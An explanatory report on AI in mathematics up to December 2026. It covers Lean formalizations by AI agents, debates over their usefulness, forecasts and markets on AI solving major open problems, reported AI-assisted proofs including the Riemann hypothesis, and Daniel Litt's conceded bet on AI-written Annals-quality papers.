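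The prime number theorem states that there are roughly x/ln(x) primes up to a large number x. The strong form also limits the error of a more refined estimate. In January 2024, Alex Kontorovich and Tao set the challenge of proving the strong form in Lean, according to *Gauss* (Lichtman and Han, 2025). Lichtman and Han's startup, Math, Inc., announced in September 2025 that its AI agent Gauss had done so in about 25,000 lines of code.

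People did much of the thinking. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said humans wrote the blueprint, though an AI produced some of its prose proofs. When Gauss got stuck, it reported why, and a mathematician added intermediate steps. People also checked the most important Lean statements by hand. Three of the files were adapted from the volunteers' earlier work, with changed statements and proofs that Gauss had repaired.

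The hand checks were necessary. Rute gave a toy example in which an AI needs the fact that 1/2 is less than 1. If it doesn't specify that these are fractions, Lean does whole-number division, gets 0 for 1/2, and accepts a proof that 0 is less than 1. The proof is valid but useless for the next step. Poiroux replied that similar errors had occurred a few times, and that Gauss had sometimes skipped the bad statement and sometimes used it.

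Kontorovich later suggested the name "quasi-autoformalization" for work with periodic human intervention. He wrote in Huschenbeth's *Discussion* (2026), a forum thread, that this would be enough for his purposes.

Gauss took about three weeks, while the human project had been running for about 18 months, but the 26-fold difference is a misleading measure of the speedup. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Kontorovich describes the volunteers as software engineers with a few hours to spare at weekends. At a workshop, participants completed the remaining goals for the project's own proof in five eight-hour days. The 18 months therefore included a lot of waiting, and many of the volunteers were there to learn Lean. Gauss also started from some of what they had written.

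### Sphere packing

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, and soon after solved the 24-dimensional case with four colleagues. The Lean project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof began in March 2024, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). In an October 2025 talk announcement, Hariharan (2025) still wrote "if this project succeeds".

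Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the human team expected to need six more months to finish the eight-dimensional proof, and that the company's AI system, Gauss, finished it in five days. People had already spent almost two years on a blueprint and a large body of code, so the five days cover only the last part of the work. The 24-dimensional proof is better evidence of what AI could do, because Gauss produced it in two weeks from the published paper, presumably with help from the code for eight dimensions. Together the two proofs took the project from 70,000 lines of code to about 200,000.

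The human team did not know this was coming. Hariharan told Scientific American that Math, Inc. shared some partial results in autumn 2025 and then stopped communicating. Poiroux said the company was too small to work on the project and improve its system at the same time, so it chose to improve the system.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Claude's run lasted from August 7 to August 17, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of copies of an internal model worked together and wrote about 13.4 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic describes the human mathematical input as occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon.

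The first attempts had failed. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, the agents lost track of where they were and repeated each other's work. The run succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia. It maps which theorems depend on which others, so each agent can pick a useful one to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which lets an agent use a theorem without making Lean recheck its proof. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for existing results.

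Buzzard compiled the code himself and confirmed that it proves the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he notes that Claude's argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. Other people had already formalized a case that includes every odd prime below 37, so this leaves no gap. The result completed Wiedijk's list.

As of December 2026, Fermat's Last Theorem has a complete formal proof, roughly three years before Buzzard's partial one was expected. His project continues. He is formalizing a more modern proof, and he promised his funders additions to Mathlib and an interactive document for exploring the argument, neither of which Claude produced. Buzzard also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his grant, which he rounds to £1 million. Anthropic says the work took about six billion output tokens (short pieces of text) but doesn't give the cost.

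Smaller jobs are cheap. Peng's colleagues at Anthropic formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days, using three consumer subscriptions. Most of Urban's topology code took two weeks and about $100 in subscription fees, or roughly 50 cents to a dollar a page.

### What a count of lines leaves out

A headline about millions of lines of code can refer to any of three separate achievements. The kernel may have accepted a proof, the theorem may be the one people care about, or others may be able to use the code. A dash in the table means there is no firm information.

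| AI formalization | Lines | Is the main statement right? | Is the code fit for a shared library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | 25,000 | People checked the key statements | Not as released, with duplicates and few definitions |
| Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | About 200,000, including human work | — | The human team discarded the AI's code for 8 dimensions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | Yes, it matches Mathlib's version | No, by Anthropic's own account |
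| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 behind the statement alone | Probably, but nobody is known to have checked every definition | — |
| The Stacks Project, an algebraic geometry reference | 16 million | — | Axiom presents it as reusable |

Even a famous theorem is easy to state slightly wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement but will never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would find the mistake. Trying to prove a statement would not reveal a mistake that left it true but too weak.

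This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom announced a formal proof of it in autumn 2026, and a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because the real group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But it does not protect against a definition so loose that it lets in extra groups.

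In OpenAI's October 2026 release, 290 theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code did not state the main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Google DeepMind warns in a notice on *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI formalizations, that people still need to check the statements.

The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is not in doubt, but the intermediate theorems are less faithful to the literature. Wiles's strategy is to suppose that a solution exists, use it to build a special equation called a Frey curve, and show that no such curve is possible. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used pairs of AI agents to compare the code with its sources and found that Claude had often proved a published theorem only for Frey curves. None of the differences turned out to be a mistake, but a mathematician who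 needs the general theorem for another purpose would still have to formalize it.

### The maintainers' objections

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. All seven are prominent in the Lean community and generally optimistic about AI. Their main example is sphere packing, where they accuse Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" the human project. The original team found it easier to start the eight-dimensional formalization again, with plenty of help from AI, than to clean up Gauss's code. Mathematicians had not seriously doubted the theorem, so verifying it was of little value in itself.

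They also think a bad formalization is worse than none, because it could use up money and discourage people from doing the job properly. Library code needs general theorems and definitions that fit together, and somebody has to keep it working as Lean changes. Even before AI produced large amounts of code, *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described ways to keep the library's maintainers from being overloaded.

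In March, Math, Inc. had agreed that organizing and maintaining formal proofs would be harder than producing them, and it had already used Gauss to cut its sphere-packing code from 500,000 lines to the 200,000 it released. The human team still decided to discard the code, which suggests that shortening it was not enough.

Anthropic would reply that checking is valuable in itself, since it expects automatic formalization to catch errors in published mathematics and save referees time. Buzzard agrees, and told Anthropic that AI formalizations were now robust enough to build on. A month later, he and his co-authors wrote that the Fermat code probably had little ongoing value. Both statements can be true if he meant that Claude could build on its own work, as it did through thousands of theorems, but that other projects would gain little from this code.

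In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more broadly that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only when people read, criticize and reuse its proof, and that mass-produced proofs will use up the limited attention people have for this. The argument is strongest for new results with unreadable proofs, like many of those in OpenAI's release. It is weaker for Fermat's Last Theorem and sphere packing, whose proofs mathematicians had studied for years before any AI formalized them.

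Some of the critics are trying to build a better alternative called Tau Ceti, a library in which AI writes all the code but people direct the work. They aim to make it general enough to reuse. Axiom Math makes a similar promise for its November 2026 formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* links each Lean result to the matching passage in the original. Whether other mathematicians build on the formalization will be a better test of it than its length.

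Asher draws the opposite conclusion from the same duplicated work. Each project now rebuilds its own background, so he wants a single coordinated effort to formalize everything as soon as possible. He cites an estimate by Jared Duker Lichtman, of Math, Inc., that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of code.

The critics' forecast is hardly slower. According to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Avigad and colleagues think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. If Lichtman's estimate is right, the whole task is about 750 times the size of the Fermat proof. At 11 days each, 750 runs would take over 22 years one after another, but under three years if eight ran at a time. Writing the code by 2029 therefore looks feasible. Reviewing it by then would be harder, because people have not yet finished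 checking even the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

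## When were AI systems expected to prove major open theorems?

Forecasters mostly expected AI to prove major open theorems in the 2030s or 2040s. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for anyone settling the Riemann hypothesis, with or without AI, was April 2044. A mathematician working with Claude proved it in November 2026. By early December, AI had also settled at least five other famous problems, though not P versus NP. Some of the forecasting questions still can't resolve yes, because their rules require either a journal paper or an AI that worked without human help.

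### What the platforms asked

Many of the questions are about the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003.

The most demanding question is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The AI has to solve one of the problems by itself, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. At various points in 2025, only 14 to 20 people had forecast on it, so a few newcomers could move the median by years. The scale starts in 2030 and groups all earlier dates together. Metaculus showed a 39% chance of a date before 2030 in January 2025 and 27% in August, although AI had reached the olympiad gold cutoff in between.

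Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were inconsistent. The April 2044 median comes from the related questions listed beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). Four months later, the list beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave December 2059, from a different question with a third as many forecasters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and stood at 2035 just before the proof. Many users rarely update their forecasts, so the active ones may have expected a proof somewhat sooner. Forecasters were much surer of the answer than of the date, with Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* at 92% in December 2024.

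The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had been more pessimistic, with a median of 27 years for an AI solving a long-standing open problem.

Manifold's traders disagreed about how much people would contribute. The market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* has companion markets for 2035 and 2050. Under the companion markets' rules, people may design, train and prompt the model, but "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". One trader asked on *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* whether a human solving a problem with significant help from AI would count. Another asked why AI would succeed alone before AI and humans did together, and thought the 2035 market should be at 5% at most. That market was at 50%, but the Riemann proof was a collaboration, which supports the trader's argument.

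In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 75% chance to no proof by either. They thought a collaboration far more likely than a proof by AI alone. In another Manifold market, on whether OpenAI would be first to prove the hypothesis, one trader put the chance that year below 1 in 100,000. The trader was right about OpenAI, but only because Anthropic's model proved the hypothesis first.

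Some rules were also loose. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* agreed that a model reciting a human's proof from memory would count. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* left P versus NP off its list and included "the Diophantine Equation", which isn't one of the problems. It resolved no in July 2025. The forecast on Metaculus' question of the same name had been 0.8%.

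Manifold's market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* used Wikipedia's list of conjectures as of August 1, 2025. Few people traded in it. In December 2025, Manifold showed a 65% chance of a success before 2032 but only 63% before 2033. These numbers are inconsistent, because any success before 2032 would also be before 2033.

The table gives the main forecasts, with the date of each reading in brackets.

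| Event | Site | Forecast | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem independently, with a journal paper | Metaculus | December 2033 (January 2025), July 2036 (July 2025), June 2035 (November 2025) | Conditions not met |
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | Metaculus | September 2031 (November 2025) | Riemann hypothesis proved, no prize awarded |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | Metaculus | 40% (December 2024), 38% (November 2025) | Good case for yes |
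| Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus | April 2044 (July 2025), 2035 (November 2026) | Proved |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | Manifold | 31% (July 2025) | Doubtful so far, because a person guided the Riemann proof |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2035 | Manifold | 50% (February 2026) | The same |
| Riemann proof by 2028: AI alone, collaboration, or none | Manifold | 3%, 8%, 86% (October 2025); 3%, 20%, 75% (February 2026) | Collaboration, but no journal paper yet |
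| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | Manifold | 13% (December 2025), 29% (April 2026) | Good case for yes |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | Manifold | 3% (April 2026) | Anthropic's model was first |

### What AI solved in 2026

In July 2026 AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that any polynomial map that passes a simple test on its derivatives has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

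The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more disproofs from that month, of the 30-year-old Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model, Astra. The company estimated that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

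On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's answer is that smooth solutions can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. MathWorld still called this a "proposed solution" in late November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on November 20.

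On October 6, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems it tried.

AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by the end of that month. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed positive number c. OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method that needs fewer steps than this for large n, however small c is. This doesn't necessarily make 3-SAT easy. A method taking 2^√n steps, for example,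 would refute the hypothesis but still need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof implies two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension.

On December 2 Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself, and the solution shows that some operators do not. On December 4 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Perelman's theorem answered a different question, about three dimensions. Computers have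 checked the main proofs of both December results and the October proofs about 3-SAT and local smoothing, so these problems are settled.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. It matters because of what it implies about prime numbers. For example, a standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a trillion, and the actual number is about 37.6 billion. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

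OpenAI's October release included a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis, called quasi-Riemann, which states that the zeros are at least a fixed distance from real part 1. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought even this was "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). As Mowshowitz describes it, Alpöge's timeline of the full proof runs from OpenAI's announcement on October 6 to November 16.

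The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The central trick is to limit the number of points of interest by using a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point of interest, there can be at most ten such points rather than 100.

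Mathematicians check for repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work toward a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift taking the place of a repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or 1,000 if X is a million. Alpöge mentions tens of steps as surprising as this one.

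The argument was too long for Alpöge, its author, to write out readably. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the attempt at a prose version passed 250,000 pages. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and five days after the announcement somebody posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer.

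There is very little room for doubt about the original proof. Sutherland (2026), who ran his checks with Claude Code, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled without errors and that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false result, assuming ordinary set theory. Sutherland had earlier said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet".

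### How much of mathematics fell

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. The count for the previous six months was 32, more than for 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. That makes the recent rate at least 70 times the average for those 34 years.

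The ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, not how hard it is. A conjecture can get many mentions because other results assume it. The 32 may also represent fewer than 32 separate breakthroughs, since one proof can settle several related conjectures, as the proof of local smoothing did. djbinder attributes the recent solutions to AI or to people with heavy AI assistance, so the count doesn't show what AI can do alone.

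Another method is to use lists that people drew up long before. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at David Hilbert's problems, Ben Green's 100 open problems and several other lists in August, and concluded only that mathematics had probably sped up. With an old list, nobody can choose the problems after seeing which ones AI solved. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis in a post quoted by Mowshowitz. People had named that problem in advance, while earlier results left open the possibility that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

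Four of the six famous problems settled since July had a negative answer, but counterexamples are a smaller share of AI results in larger samples. They made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. These samples don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

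### Does the Riemann proof settle the strictest question?

The Metaculus question about an AI "operating independently" has four main conditions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly meets two of them, because the hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem and has been solved.

The proof probably fails the third condition, because Alpöge chose the approach, which is a large part of research. A lenient judge could say that every mathematician builds on other people's ideas and that Claude did most of the work, but it is hard to see what "independently" would exclude if it allowed a human to choose the approach. The proof more clearly fails Manifold's rule against new human insights.

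The fourth condition, publication in a peer-reviewed journal, has not been met yet. If people simplify the argument and write it up for a journal, a judge would have to decide whether the paper still contains the AI's own proof.

The Navier-Stokes solution doesn't settle the forecasting question. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Smithsonian magazine reports that two researchers were already working on the problem when OpenAI assigned its agents to it, and that a dispute over credit followed. The question should therefore stay open, even though AI has done most of what the question's title suggests.

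A question tied to the $1 million prize would take even longer to resolve. The table uses the conditions in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018). In November 2026, MathWorld listed the same requirements for publication, acceptance and waiting.

| Condition for the prize | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A complete solution to the official problem | Proved in Lean, but the institute has not ruled |
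| Publication in a refereed outlet of worldwide repute | Not yet |
| At least two years since that publication | Not started |
| General acceptance among mathematicians | Checked by many people, but not yet widely understood |
| A person to receive the prize | Alpöge might qualify, but Claude presumably would not |

The institute can relax its rules on where a solution is published if experts think the solution is likely to be correct, but the two-year wait would still apply. Even if a journal had published the proof on December 4, 2026, the earliest possible award would be in December 2028. The institute awarded Perelman his prize in 2010, about seven years after the last of his papers.

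Acceptance may be the hardest condition. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The doubt about correctness is weak, given the number of independent checks. But the lack of understanding matters for the prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute wants acceptance to come from understanding as well as correctness. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but said the road to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The association's objection doesn't show that mathematicians in general reject the proof. Its members speak only for themselves, as Aaronson (2026) had pointed out in October in *The Mathocalypse*.

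Assigning credit could also be complicated. The Clay Mathematics Institute gives special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on ideas published earlier, and it can include their author in the award. Since Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI result, the institute may have to consider work from a rival company.

### What is still open

P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026. The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture were also open, according to MathWorld's late-November list. The Yang-Mills problem is half solved. An AI built the required quantum theory, and a group of experts who examined the Lean version confirmed that it satisfies the necessary axioms. Nobody has yet proved that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle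 has a mass above zero.

In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected P versus NP to be settled in September 2072. A year later, the Riemann proof led traders on Kalshi to raise the price for a resolution before 2028 from 5% to over 50% in about a week, according to Mowshowitz. They also gave a 16% chance of a resolution before 2027, which was only 37 days away. Mowshowitz thought that the 16% was too high, and that the original 5% and the prices for 2029 and later were too low. The jump is oddly large, because the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much more relevant to P versus NP than the Riemann proof is, and the refutation had been public for weeks while the price was still 5%.

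## What did mathematicians predict and bet about AI research?

Mathematicians' predictions of when AI would be able to do research ranged from roughly right to far too late. In 2023 Terence Tao expected AI to be a trustworthy co-author by 2026, which was close. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave three-to-one odds against AI writing papers at the level of the field's top journal by 2030. He conceded the bet in August 2026, although he thought no AI had yet met its terms.

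### The terms of the bet

On March 9, 2025, Litt started a thread on X mocking the idea that AI would soon be better than people at everything. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, proposed a bet in the discussion that followed. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

Those stakes break even at a probability of 25%, where Besiroglu's expected gain (0.25 × $750) and expected loss (0.75 × $250) are both $187.50. The odds imply only that Litt thought the chance was at most about 25% and that Besiroglu thought it was at least that. But New Scientist (2026) reported 25% as Litt's estimate, and Litt has used the figure himself.

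Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a Manifold market on the bet, gave these conditions:

- By March 2030, the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*.
- They must do new research without detailed guidance on the mathematics.
- Each paper may use up to $100,000 of computing, a rough guess at what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it.
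- Litt decides who has won.

Litt added that the AI had to be able to do this repeatedly, though he would probably accept a single achievement as large as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also foresaw that AI might write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and he intended to favor Besiroglu if the result was unclear. This partly makes up for having one of the bettors as judge.

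The bet was about AI working alone. Litt thought it "quite likely" that AI would be involved in an *Annals* paper by 2030 but "quite unlikely" that it could produce one by itself.

One trader on the market calculated that if Besiroglu won, an AI could match the annual output of the *Annals*, about 40 papers, for $4 million at $100,000 each. For $400 million it could produce 100 times as much, which the trader guessed would be worth more than all the mathematics humans produce in a year. Another trader put the probability of a Besiroglu win in single digits, because public models kept making serious mistakes on anything nonstandard. The market probability was higher than Litt's and at one point stood at 63%.

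### Why Litt expected to win, and why he gave up

Litt explained his doubts in an interview with Epoch AI, which The Algorithmic Bridge dates to January 2026. He thought the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as easy or medium olympiad problems. When he asked models for ideas on deep problems in his own field, the answers were almost always nonsense. In algebraic geometry, the models seemed to look for a published result close to the question and add a step or two.

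Litt also doubted that AI could learn to work with a new kind of mathematical object. A person becomes familiar with such an object by trying out examples for months. He thought a model could read the paper introducing the object but would need retraining to become as familiar with it. He had not seen AI produce an interesting new definition, a good conjecture or a new technique, any of which would have impressed him.

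By then Litt had also decided that the bet was a poor test of whether AI would be better than top mathematicians at research in general, which was what he and Besiroglu had been arguing about. Some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year, and Litt had written only one, but he could still prove theorems that they could not. An AI might likewise write excellent papers without making other mathematicians redundant.

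In the interview, Litt put the probability at 25% or a little higher. Weeks later, after First Proof tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' research, he expected to lose. AI seems to have solved as many as eight of the problems at least partially, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Litt told the magazine that this was better than he had expected.

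The results prompted Daniel Litt to write an essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), in which he admitted that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He expected to lose his bet, even though the essay describes the standard as "the best few papers published in 2025", which is harder to meet than the level of an ordinary *Annals* paper.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* without hesitation if a person had written it. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second round of First Proof. Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that solutions to seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems.

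On August 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, and Litt conceded the bet within days. He told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. None of the ten problems was mainly about number theory, and people had worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers. OpenAI's cost estimate comes to about $200 per problem, a five-hundredth of the bet's cost limit, though it leaves out failed attempts.

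Levent Alpöge then tried the same ten problems on Claude Fable 5, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that half were solved within 24 hours. This is good evidence of the repeatability Litt had asked for, because a second company's model could do much of the same work, though only after somebody had chosen the problems.

Litt thinks he made two mistakes. He had expected that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but AI's good work so far covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also thought that models needed certain human skills they lacked. Some of those skills were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' enormous knowledge made up for their absence.

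As of December 2026, Besiroglu has won by concession, more than three years early. Whether AI has since met the written terms is less clear. The Riemann hypothesis is a number theory problem and more than important enough, but Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI's weaker quasi-Riemann result from October may fit the terms better, if the model worked without detailed guidance and stayed within the budget.

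Litt made several other forecasts in the January interview, with mixed results.

| Litt's forecast, January 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may resolve a "mildly interesting" conjecture within a year | Happened many times |
| 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Proved after ten months |
| At most one Millennium Prize problem solved within ten years | Riemann proved, and OpenAI has a proposed solution to Navier-Stokes |
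| AI solves no Millennium problem by itself within ten years | Still true on a strict reading, because people took part in both |

The 15% forecast receives a penalty of 2.7 bits under logarithmic scoring. Litt predicted the mathematics more accurately than the date. He expected a proof to adapt a known argument from the related problem about polynomials. The actual proof does so, though it uses Stepanov's argument and Litt had mentioned Weil's.

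### The argument from timescales

A few days after AI's gold-medal Olympiad scores in July 2025, Litt argued that they did not mean AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis (quoted in Willison 2025). Olympiad contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt expected AI to have trouble with long projects for the same reasons it could not do many other jobs, including poor long-term planning and a lack of clear rewards to learn from.

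A rough calculation shows why this seemed to leave plenty of time. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is about 670 times as long as an olympiad problem takes, or between nine and ten doublings. If the length of task that AI could handle doubled every seven months, for example, it would reach six months around the start of 2031. On that assumption, a 25% chance by March 2030 looks sensible.

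But the calculation works only if the time people need to solve a problem is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. There was evidence against this before the 2025 olympiad. By late May of that year, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work.

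Litt told Epoch AI that he didn't much like measuring a problem's difficulty by how long a person takes to solve it. A professional mathematician might take longer than a good student to solve an olympiad problem, because the student has practiced a limited set of techniques and the professional would try many approaches.

The best case from 2026 is a quantum computing problem that Henry Yuen worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. It concerns games in which two players who share quantum particles must answer questions without communicating. If they can't win one game for certain, their chance of winning many copies at once should shrink exponentially as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved a weaker version, which guarantees only a much slower decrease. A month before the August announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the exponential version without much progress, but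 Astra then proved it.

In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Yuen says the proof continues from where the 2016 paper stopped, using techniques that specialists in other areas probably already knew. A person might need years to find and learn those techniques, but a model has already been trained on much of that literature. Yuen's two years therefore covered work that Astra could largely skip. Yuen expected to be able to check the calculations in an afternoon but still did not see why anyone would have thought of the approach.

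Lack of attention can also make a problem look harder than it is. Litt told Epoch AI that for some open problems, perhaps ten people understand the wording, and they may all have been too busy to try. Such a problem can stay open for decades even if it would take only a few days to solve.

AI systems also became better at long projects. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem ran for 11 days. In an account quoted by Willison, OpenAI says it began running agents on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumors on September 1, 2026, and that they resolved one on a Saturday that month. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on September 8, so the agents must have taken less than a week.

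The argument from timescales was therefore inaccurate about when AI would solve problems that people had already stated. It has been more accurate about research that doesn't start from a stated problem, such as inventing a theory that others find worth using. When AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, Gowers called the result amazing but noted that a counterexample is not a grand theory, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

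### Gowers, Tao and Buzzard

In *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000), Gowers asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He imagined a mathematician talking through a problem with a computer that suggested standard methods and ruled out bad ideas, and he expected computers eventually to become better than people at proving theorems. A deadline 99 years away is almost useless for scoring a forecast, but the kind of conversation he imagined became ordinary within about 25 years. By the end of 2026, computers had also proved theorems that people had tried and failed to prove, so 2099 looks far too late a date for computers to surpass people.

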